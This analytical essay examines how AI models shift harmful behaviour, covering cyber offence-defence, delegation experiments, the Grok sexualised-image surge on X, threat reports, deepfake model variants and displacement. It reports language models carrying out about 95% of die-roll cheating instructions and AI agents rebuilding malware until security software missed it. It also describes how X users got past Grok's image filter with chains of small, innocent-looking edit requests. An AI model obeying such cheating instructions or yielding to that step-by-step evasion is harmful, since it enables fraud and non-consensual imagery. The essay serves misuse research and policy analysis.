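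Attackers can also get in without exploiting a flaw in the software, for example by using a password they have obtained, and a proof about a software library would not stop them. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems they were not supposed to reach. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed login details.

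### When a shared capability helps attackers more

The offence-defence balance is the relative cost of attacking and defending. It favours attackers when defenders have to spend more than a pound to offset each extra pound attackers spend. A model that helps both sides can still shift the balance if one side can make better use of it.

Attackers may benefit more than defenders, and one reason is that companies take time to install fixes. Suppose a software maker releases a fix, and attackers study it to find the flaw. If they need 30 days to build an exploit and a company installs the fix after 20, the company is safe. If a model reduces the attackers' work to 5 days, the company is exposed for 15. The model may also have helped the software maker write the fix, but the fix doesn't protect the company until it is installed, which can require testing the update and taking machines offline.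 A company that installs fixes within 3 days is safe in both cases.

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, which shortens the time companies have to react. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Finding more flaws also gives defenders more patches to install. The Record quotes the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse telling organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for flaws that had gone unnoticed for years.

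Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that an attacker usually knows at once whether an exploit has worked, and can try again if it has not. Automated tools do well on problems like this. A defender often cannot tell whether a measure has succeeded, and works on systems that other people are using. Martin gives Chismon's example of a patch that takes down the network employees use to work remotely. A human therefore has to approve each step, and Chismon concludes that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This disadvantage could shrink as engineers find safer ways to automate defence, but Chismon says this will take time and research.

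The third condition is who gets the capability first. Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but its value depends on how long it lasts and how much they fix in that time. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments no longer think they can keep such capabilities away from malicious users. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI cut its estimate of how long capabilities take to double from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. If open-weight models follow a few months behind, the head start could do a lot for a browser that updates itself overnight, but little for a company that takes a year to replace vulnerable equipment.

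A head start could still have lasting value, because attackers can't use a flaw once it is fixed everywhere. The curl result gives some reason for optimism, since Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw after several rounds of scanning with earlier tools. If the model is much better at finding flaws than those tools, well-maintained software may eventually run short of flaws that attackers can use. But curl's maintainer thought it was not much better, in which case a later model might find more. Either way, the next version of the software can introduce new flaws.

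### Whether the tilt belongs to the capability or the field

Among the harms considered here, the evidence that models help is strongest for breaking into poorly maintained computer systems. In biology, models clearly help novices answer difficult questions, but in 2025 their help with laboratory work was small and uncertain. None of these studies measured fraud, which models very plausibly make easier, though how much is unknown.

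Defenders also need exploits, to check whether a suspected flaw is real, so being able to write them doesn't by itself make a model favour attack. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is so good at building exploits. In the patching example, both companies face attackers with the same model, but only the slower company is in more danger than before. The skill is more useful to attackers because so many organisations are slow to install fixes.

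The tilt towards harmful uses depends on both the model and the conditions in the field where it is used. Companies were slow to install updates long before 2026, but GPT-6 Astra could break into AISI's network and GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Conditions in cybersecurity might improve as companies patch faster and verify more software, while those in biology could get worse. Hong and colleagues note that their trial did not test models connected to tools that automate laboratory work, which could remove some of the manual difficulty that held their novices back.

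How much easier a model makes harmful uses can therefore change while the model stays the same. This matters most for open-weight models, because people may keep using copies for years after the developer tested the model. If a trial finds that such a model gives novices no useful help, that may no longer be true once novices can have an automated laboratory do their lab work.

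## Whether default behaviour draws more people into misuse

To estimate a, the share of people who attempt a harm, researchers have to let people choose whether to try and count how many do. Uplift studies ask everyone to try, so they cannot measure a. Psychologists have given people this choice in studies of petty cheating. The closest equivalent for serious misuse is an unplanned case from around the start of 2026, when users of X made large numbers of sexualised images with Grok.

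A product's default behaviour could draw more people into misuse in several ways. The simplest is by saving effort, since someone who would never learn to edit photographs may still type a one-line request. A product can also accept vague instructions, so that users get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Handing over the act may create moral distance, a feeling of being less responsible for what someone or something else does. Some products suggest the harmful step themselves, like the imaginary chatbot that offers to chase people who ignored a fake message from a bank. And if a product never refuses, users never have to stop and decide whether to carry on. Most of these would weaken people's reluctance to do something they already found tempting, whereas Verbeek claimed that an artefact can give them a new aim.

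### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured cheating with a game. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each result and earned one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

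In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to have a simple computer program report for them, and each group instructed it differently. The second study repeated the experiment with 801 people but made the program optional, and about half chose to use it. Honesty rates were almost the same in both studies.

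| How participants reported the rolls | What cheating required | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Reporting a false number | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | Writing a rule that gave a false number | about 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train the program | Choosing examples with inflated reports | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Turning the dial away from accuracy | about 15% |

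Anyone could have cheated without the program by typing a six, but more people were willing to cheat with it, so this is evidence of an inviting tendency rather than an enabling one.

The researchers had not expected the fall from 95% to 75%. Writing a false rule is as explicit as telling a lie, so vagueness cannot explain why more people wrote false rules than told lies. Moral distance might explain it, but so might effort, since one false rule replaces several lies. Vagueness is the most natural explanation for the much lower figures in the last two rows.

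The jump from 5% to 85% probably exaggerates how much the dial increased deliberate dishonesty. The dial had seven positions, and the researchers counted every position except "maximize accuracy" as at least partial cheating, so someone who set it at random had a six in seven chance, or 86%, of counting as a cheat. A person who nudged an unfamiliar dial towards the middle may not have felt that they were lying. But the dial very probably did increase cheating, because the researchers found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported and when they gave the ends of the dial different labels.

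About half of the participants chose to use the program, whichever method they had for instructing it. Köbis and colleagues had also predicted that more people would use it when the instructions could be vague. The result suggests that the dial made its users less honest without attracting more users.

### Asking in ordinary language

People usually instruct a general-purpose model in words, and the evidence that this kind of instruction draws them into misuse is much weaker. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as for written rules. There was no good evidence that participants asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

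People can still hint at what they want in ordinary language. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Most participants who wrote instructions evidently hinted less than the dial's users did.

A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and a 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The researchers point out that a gap of two percentage points could cost a tax authority a lot of money, but it is much smaller than the effect of the dial. An AI agent that accepts a broad goal and works out the steps by itself may be more like the dial than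 like a chatbot, though the experiments did not test one.

Other experiments give some support to moral distance. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT in making the transfer. About 35% chose to do so, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than those who didn't. Generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which makes it less plausible that those who involved it gave less because they were more selfish to begin with. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) reports earlier experiments in which people were more willing to use deceptive tactics when a bot negotiated for them.

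Delegating to a machine does not necessarily protect someone from disapproval. In a similar game, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people considered a stingy offer less acceptable when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a human made it. Someone who expects that reaction might hesitate to delegate, at least if others will find out.

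No other research group appears to have published a direct replication of the die-roll studies. The same team partially replicated them in the tax study, which confirmed the finding about obedience more clearly than the one about what people ask for.

### How readily models comply

Köbis and colleagues then passed the instructions to human agents and language models. For the die-roll task, they recruited 975 people as agents and paid them to follow instructions. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

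The die-roll task was also the one on which the models differed. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers suggest that the models were more cautious about tax because it is associated with well-known rules. If so, this resembles the result in *PropensityBench*, where o4-mini chose a harmful tool far less often when the tool's name revealed the harm.

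The team tested three reminders as safeguards: a statement that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting rolls under any circumstances. They tried each reminder both in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, and at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually refused to cheat after any of the six versions, but the other three models usually still complied with requests to cheat unless they received that version.

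In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan calls this a paradox, because a user who wants to cheat won't add an instruction forbidding it. The company could add the instruction automatically, as the researchers did. The greater difficulty is that the instruction has to name the specific wrongdoing, and the company behind a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance which of thousands of tasks a user will give it.

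These figures cannot rank the models people use now, because all four date from 2023 or 2024 and the comparison covers two kinds of petty dishonesty. A model's rate of compliance also varies with the kind of harm. Köbis and colleagues cite tests in which leading models mostly refused to produce hate speech or advise on crime, and others in which the same models readily wrote misleading medical information or malicious code. A useful comparison of current products would send each one identical requests, using the settings ordinary customers get, and report the results separately for each harm.

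It is also unclear how much refusals affect a. A refusal directly lowers s, because the user doesn't get what they asked for. It might also discourage the user from trying again, or discourage others who hear about it from trying at all. But these participants wrote their instructions before any agent had responded, so the experiments cannot show whether refusals discourage people.

### From a few cents to serious harm

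Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating in the die-roll game. They risked no punishment, and the money came from the researchers. Rahwan defends the game by arguing that people who cheat in it are also more likely to dodge fares, skip work or use deceptive sales practices. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), which used the game to study AI-written advice, cites similar evidence.

That evidence is about which people cheat, so it shows that the game measures something real about a person's honesty. It doesn't show that changing the game so that people cheat more would also make them commit more crimes. Someone may turn a dial for a few extra cents but have no interest in stealing from a pensioner, however easy the software makes it. The game is also poorly suited to measuring rare behaviour. If one person in a thousand attempts a fraud, a study with 150 people in each group will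 usually find no fraudsters, and would miss a feature that doubled their number.

Vagueness matters most where the dishonest goal looks like an innocent one. A manager might reasonably give the instruction "Maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues give the example of a rental pricing algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing, and whose marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". People can ignore dishonesty in a similar way with tax returns, product reviews and sales messages. It is harder to think of a vague instruction that would lead to a phishing attack on a named company.

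Some of the harm from vague goals would not be misuse, because misuse has to be deliberate. A user who asks for more profit without considering how the machine will get it is careless, while one who expects it to cheat is misusing it. Rahwan notes that the two users might leave identical records. The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that some ways of instructing a machine lead more people into small, deniable dishonesty.

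### The surge on X

The misuse of Grok on X was large in scale. Grok has its own app and website, but it also has an account on X. At the end of 2025, any user could tag that account in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask for changes, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, compare this with the four steps it used to take to make and spread a sexual image of a real person. Someone had to find a capable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single reply was enough. People who lacked the skill could already ask others to make the image, but Cui, Wu and Zhang found in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) that on a 4chan board used for such requests, only 22.6% received a response.

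When users asked Grok for an image of someone, that person usually had no say. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the research group AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. Almost all the posts were replies, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests, but the most common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini".

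According to Conger and colleagues, interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Tweet Binder, an analytics company, counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The journalists estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of about 3 million is higher partly because it included men and children. The Center also counted anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear, so some of its images may have been harmless or consensual.

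Such estimates depend heavily on what people count. Indicator reports that Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, which the company called a conservative estimate. The Center's figure works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. But classification errors can't explain the increase, because even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, 1.8 million would be nearly six times as many.

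This is strong evidence that many more attempts took place on X, but weaker evidence that more people made them, because one user can ask for dozens of images. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, so the surge was not due to a few heavy users, but the counts do not show how many of those users had made such images before with other software. The Grok surge probably drew in many newcomers, but we can't convert its size into a value for *a* without knowing who they were.

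### What the model could do and what the product allowed

Grok could already undress people in photographs in May 2025, seven months before such requests became a craze. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study of the technologies behind such images, cites a 404 Media report from that May with the headline "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". In between, xAI may have improved the model, but it also added one-click editing, and its owner, Elon Musk, showed millions of followers what the tool could do.

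Public replies then helped advertise this use, because anyone who scrolled past an altered photograph could see the request that had produced it and copy the wording. The Guardian reports that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of them requests for non-consensual images, and found users coaching each other on prompts. This resembles suggestion by the product, although other users made the suggestions and the product displayed them.

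The restrictions in January separated ability from settings more clearly, because the company changed what one of its products did by default but left the ability available in another. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly once only paying users could make them through the Grok account. The technical limits of 14 January were supposed to stop the account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothes, even for paying users. That day, Peters (2026), in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, found that a free account on the separate Grok app could still make such images.

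Charging for access restricts N, the number of people who can use the feature, and the technical measures lower s. We can't tell directly from either how many people with access would have tried. The fall in images may also be partly due to the investigations that several governments had opened, X's threats against users, and people getting bored.

Fontana and colleagues measured what remained between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and examined roughly 50,000 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing intimate images of real people that a user had requested, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of those examined. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

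| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal clothing, such as a bikini | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | A sexualised image of a woman | at least 41% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | A person in a sexual pose or revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% of images |
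| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | An intimate image of a real person that a user had explicitly requested | about 3% of conversations with images |

The early studies judged what the pictures looked like, while Fontana and colleagues also required an explicit request, so the 65% and 3% in the last column do not show a fall. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say that they cannot tell whether the rate went up or down. They looked only at conversations in which Grok made an image, so their figure measures successful misuse and leaves out every request that Grok refused.

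The study does show how users got past the remaining limits. Many asked for a series of small changes, such as opening two buttons, making the fabric sheer or altering the pose. Each request can look innocent without the photograph and the earlier messages. Users were also indirect in the die-roll game, but here they may have worded requests this way more to get past a filter than to ease their conscience.

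Peters reports that X and Musk gave a different explanation from the one these changes suggest, blaming "user requests" and occasions when "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts does something unexpected". Hacking may account for some of the images, but in December a plain request was enough to make Grok show a stranger in a bikini. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reports that Grok's own account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". Since a chatbot writes that account's posts, this is poor evidence of what the company believed. The account stopped fulfilling such requests once X decided that it should, which is better evidence that safeguards had been lacking.

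### Warnings and friction

Friction means anything that makes an action slower or more awkward without preventing it, such as a fee or an extra confirmation. Grok's paywall is the closest thing to field evidence on friction, although several other things changed in the same fortnight. A paywall should affect casual users most, and what Fontana and colleagues found afterwards fits this. The 1,526 images came from 839 users, about 4% of those who had asked for any image. A fifth of the 839 asked repeatedly and accounted for 56% of the images, and nine people accounted for a fifth of the images. Without similar figures for December, nobody can say whether friction had removed the casual users or whether misuse had always been this concentrated.

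In the Max Planck interview, Köbis describes follow-up work relevant to warnings, led by Neele Engelmann. Explaining to participants how the machine worked did not reduce unethical use, but calling a setting "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize profit" did. This result, though limited to a laboratory game, is what one would expect if people were using vagueness as an excuse, since only the honest label removes it.

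Committed users seem able to ignore even a threat of punishment, which is a stronger kind of warning. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or generated, without consent. A large website for sexual deepfakes closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, compared the deepfake sections of three other sites with those sites' sections for other pornography. Activity in the deepfake sections did not fall below the level expected without these events, and in several respects it rose. They also found no sign that the sites were removing images, so users may have judged correctly that nobody was enforcing the law. People who visit such forums have already decided to seek out deepfakes, and a warning might work better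 on someone who has just seen a joke about bikinis on X.

Köbis and colleagues propose making it easy for people to do tasks themselves instead of delegating them to a machine. After trying both, 74% of their participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The proposal makes sense for tax returns but offers little for image editing, because most users could not do that work without the machine.

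None of this is a field trial of a warning. In such a trial, a company would pick a type of request that is sometimes abusive, show a notice to a random half of the people who make it, and count how many in each half continue. It would also need to follow both groups for some weeks, in case people who stopped tried again with different wording. A company ought to refuse requests for sexual images of strangers without running an experiment first. A trial makes more sense for requests that are often honest, such as requests to write a message from a bank, because refusing them all would also block the bank's own staff.

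## What recorded misuse shows, and whether blocked users find other means

Without such trials, most evidence about real misuse comes from press reports and from what AI companies publish about users they have banned. These records show fairly well what people try to do with models, but not how often they try. They also contain some evidence about what people do once a company blocks them, which matters because restricting a model prevents little harm if everyone it stops can use another one.

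### Which harms recur

For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In about nine out of ten, people used the ordinary abilities of an AI system rather than attacking the system. The most common tactic was to impersonate a real person, usually with cloned audio or video. In one case, a finance worker sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake versions of several colleagues.

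The researchers also recorded people's goals. Of the tactics recorded, 27% aimed to sway public opinion, 21% to make money from things such as mass-produced books and "undressing" services, and 18% to commit fraud. About 6% aimed to harass people, and only about 1% were for cyberattacks. Most of the cases required little technical skill, and forgery and impersonation are much older than generative AI.

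Company reports from 2026 describe far more hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. For instance, a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security software and rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

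Google's Threat Intelligence Group saw a similar change. In February, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to speed up researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By November, Google was describing a move from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

Better models probably explain much of the increase in hacking, but the earlier figure of 1% also reflects who kept the record. Journalists notice a fake video of a politician because it circulates in public, whereas a break-in may leave no sign that AI was involved. An AI company sees the attacker's requests for code but may never see the damage. Anthropic groups its cases into seven areas, including surveillance and weapons development, but none covers intimate images, presumably because people use Claude mainly for text and code.

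Fraud and influence operations recur in both kinds of record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert propaganda. In August, OpenAI banned the accounts of criminals in Poipet, Cambodia, who used ChatGPT for romance, investment and police-impersonation scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

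AI is usually only one part of such operations. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes propagandists who used ChatGPT for mundane tasks, including extracting usernames from text and polishing their work reports.

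An elaborate influence operation may achieve very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank that had its own index of national "sovereignty" but seems to have reached only small audiences. The number of influence operations is therefore a poor guide to how many people they influenced, and an even poorer guide to how many they would have influenced without AI.

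### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Calculating how often people misuse a model requires the number of misuses and the total number of uses. Threat reports rarely give the total, and they cover only some of the misuses. Anthropic warns that the cases it reports "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This group is much larger, but it includes only people whom its automated safeguards and investigators caught.

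Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose a company bans 800 accounts one year and 1,600 the next. Misuse may have doubled, the company may have become twice as good at catching it, or the company may have twice as many customers, with the same small share of criminals among them.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos. Google sees somewhat more. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both the use of Gemini, Google's own model, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates attacks for the victims.

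Nobody keeps a central record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate the share of misuse that involves closed models, by an unknown amount. They may also over-represent careless criminals, such as one data thief in Anthropic's report who had exposed a server's address and left login details in the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers scams, blackmail and intimate images well documented as harms, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

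Even without rates, the reports are some evidence of an enabling tendency. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals. One of its examples is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political organisations and took about 140,000 records, some of which revealed people's political opinions. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but it is the company's judgement, made without a control group.

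Not all of these people were beginners. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The reports are even weaker evidence of an inviting tendency, because they cover only people who were already attacking someone. They cannot show how many of those people would not have hacked anyone if Claude had not existed.

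### Deepfake models on demand

Downloads from public websites leave a record that private chats do not. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used this record to count variants of image models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. Most were small add-ons that leave the base model's parameters unchanged. Some creators reported needing only about 20 pictures of a person to make one, and a good home computer can run the training.

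The researchers first searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for variants that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. An initial check suggested that almost all were for making realistic pictures of identifiable people. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, mainly actors and musicians. However, one tagged variant depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

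About 14.5% of the variants also had the tag "sexy", while well under 1% had the tag "nude". The second figure may be low because Civitai prohibits sexual images of real people, which gives creators a reason to avoid the tag. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the variants produced. Download counts also don't measure how many people used the variants or how many images they made, since one person might download fifty variants and never use them, or download one and make thousands of images.

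For a second count, the researchers labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion (2022) and Flux (August 2024), two families of base model, by hand from their names and descriptions. About 96% of the deepfake variants they identified depicted women.

| Base model | Deepfake share on Hugging Face | Deepfake share on Civitai | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.3% (11 of 3,872) | 11% (799 of 7,119) | 7% |
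| Flux | 14.5% (186 of 1,286) | 35% (1,085 of 3,072) | 29% |

Flux variants were about four times as likely as Stable Diffusion variants to be deepfake models. The difference appears on both sites, so where people upload Flux variants does not fully explain it. The number of new celebrity variants on Civitai also jumped in the month Flux came out, which would not have happened if creators had merely switched from one base model to the other. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux attracted creators because it makes better images and is cheap to adapt.

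The comparison is still slightly biased against Flux. Many of the Stable Diffusion variants may date from 2022 or 2023, when fewer people were making deepfakes with any model. Comparing variants from the same months would remove this problem. The search also found only variants with the base model in their names, so it missed most of the 34,439 in the first count.

The website seems to matter at least as much as the base model. Among Stable Diffusion variants, the share of deepfakes was about forty times higher on Civitai than on Hugging Face. Some of this gap may come from the method, since the researchers counted only one type of add-on on Civitai. But the sites' rules also differed. Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their consent, though it did not always enforce this, while Civitai's rules mainly covered the pictures on display. Civitai did enforce its ban on realistic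 depictions of children, and the researchers found no variants designed to make them.

### What the base model adds and what the adapter adds

The person who makes a variant, not the developer of the base model, chooses whose face it reproduces. But the variant depends on the base model's ability to draw a realistic body and learn a new face from a few photographs. These capabilities give the base model an enabling tendency towards deepfakes.

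Adapters also greatly increase the number of people who can make deepfakes, because someone who would never train a model can download another person's work in a few seconds. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the celebrity variants on Civitai, which were downloaded an average of roughly 5,300 times per uploader. Almost half of these users had uploaded just one variant, while one had uploaded 975.

In other cases the person who adapts the model contributes most of the harm. Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe one such case, GPT-4chan, in *Moderating model marketplaces*. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, a general-purpose language model, and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. His bot then posted there over 30,000 times. Hugging Face first considered keeping the model online with more warnings and without its one-click demo, but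 eventually blocked it. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

Gorwa and Veale think models are tools but also contain content, which makes them harder to moderate than a video or a post. GPT-4chan, a modified version of GPT-J, got its hatefulness mainly from the posts Kilcher chose to train it on. An unmodified GPT-J could produce offensive text too, but GPT-4chan's behaviour seems to be poor evidence of what GPT-J does by default.

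An experiment could separate the two contributions for deepfakes. Researchers could adapt several base models in the same way, using photographs of volunteers, and ask other people how convincing the resulting deepfakes are. If every base model did equally well, the choice of base model would matter little. If one did much better or needed far fewer photographs, its developer would have contributed more to the deepfakes than the other developers did.

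### Whether blocked users switch

Displacement occurs when people who are prevented from doing something in one way do it in another. Critics of restrictions on AI often argue that anyone refused by one model will use a different one, so only honest users lose out. On this view, the model's excess harm is close to zero.

Displacement can be partial, so blocking users can prevent some harm even if most of them switch to another model. Suppose a company blocks 1,000 fraudsters who each had a 10% chance of success and would have committed 100 frauds between them. If 700 switch to a weaker model that gives them an 8% chance and the rest give up, they commit 56, so the block prevents 44 frauds.

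Threat reports contain some evidence that people switch between models. OpenAI notes that the groups it investigates sometimes use different models at different stages of their work. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of deepfake forums is also consistent with users moving to other sites, since activity elsewhere did not fall after a large site closed.

Other people regain access to the same model. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Banning someone's account achieves little if they can keep using the model with another customer's key.

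But some criminals' efforts to get access suggest that other models are not perfect substitutes. A Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It never succeeded. The group would have had less reason to try if a free model had served it equally well. However, stolen access has other attractions. The owner of a stolen access key pays the bill and appears responsible for the attack, and the thief can resell the key.

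Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. The reason is unclear. Their strong safeguards may have deterred people, but Fable went on general release only in June and the report's cases end in August, so there was little time for misuse to appear. Hackers may also have used Anthropic's less restricted models instead, which would be displacement within one company's products.

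### Evidence from gas and guns

Research on other artefacts gives a better idea of how completely people usually switch to other means when one is removed. Until the 1960s, British homes used gas made from coal, which contained a lot of carbon monoxide. In 1963, more than 40% of people who died by suicide in England and Wales used this gas. Suppliers then replaced it with less poisonous gas, mainly for economic reasons, and by 1975 suicides by gas had almost disappeared.

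The total number of suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, as the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew showed in 1988. It would have stayed roughly the same if everyone had turned to another method. Deaths from gas fell by roughly 2,300 a year and deaths from all methods by about 2,000, so other methods seem to have replaced only a small part of the gas deaths. Suicide was rising in most other European countries over the same period, which makes it less likely that something else caused the fall. The most likely explanation is that many suicidal crises pass, and that the alternatives were less accessible or more frightening than the gas already in the home.

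Studies of assault address a different possibility, that people switch to other means but do less damage. In 1958 the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued that few gun killings would be avoided without guns, because the attackers would use something else. Franklin Zimring tested this with Chicago police records in 1968 and found that gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill as knife attacks. However, people determined to kill may be more likely to choose a gun, which would make guns look deadlier than they are.

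Anthony Braga and Philip Cook reduced this problem in 2018 by comparing shootings in Boston with each other. The odds that a victim died were about four and a half times as high with a large-calibre gun as with a small-calibre one. The attacks were otherwise similar, including in the number and location of wounds, so the attackers' determination probably does not explain the difference. Fewer people would have died if attackers had been unable to get large-calibre guns, even if they had all used small-calibre ones instead.

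Both cases count against the general claim that people who want to do harm will always find an equally effective way to do it, though neither is very close to AI misuse. A person in despair differs from a fraud network with salaries to pay, and most shootings are over in seconds, whereas a fraudster can spend a week looking for a new model.

### When a model that is months behind is good enough

Displacement is likely to be incomplete if the next-best means works less well, if switching takes more effort, skill or money than some people will put in, or if some people lose the wish to do harm before they switch. None of these conditions holds if people can find an equally good free product with a single search.

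In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have historically been six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks. Users can also remove the safeguards on an open-weight model. Rescorla concludes that stopping sophisticated users from misusing AI is impractical, and that policy for open-weight models should focus on the effects of misuse.

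How much the delay matters depends on the harm. A year-old open-weight model can already write a fluent message that pretends to be from a bank, so a better model may do little to improve a fraudster's chance of success. Fraud networks also have the time and money to switch models. All three conditions probably fail for them, and a refusal by ChatGPT may delay them by only an afternoon.

For hacking, whether the first condition holds depends on the target. The NCSC found attackers doing well with cheap open models against poorly maintained systems, where a better model may not be necessary. But a criminal limited to an older model such as GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably have failed against the well-defended network in AISI's test, so the condition holds for difficult targets.

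Casual users are more likely to meet the other two conditions. The most capable open-weight models need specialised hardware. Smaller ones run on a laptop, but users have to find and install them. The number of images from Grok fell after X restricted the feature, although deepfake model variants had been downloadable for years. This suggests that many users did not think switching was worth the trouble, but nobody tracked whether they went elsewhere.

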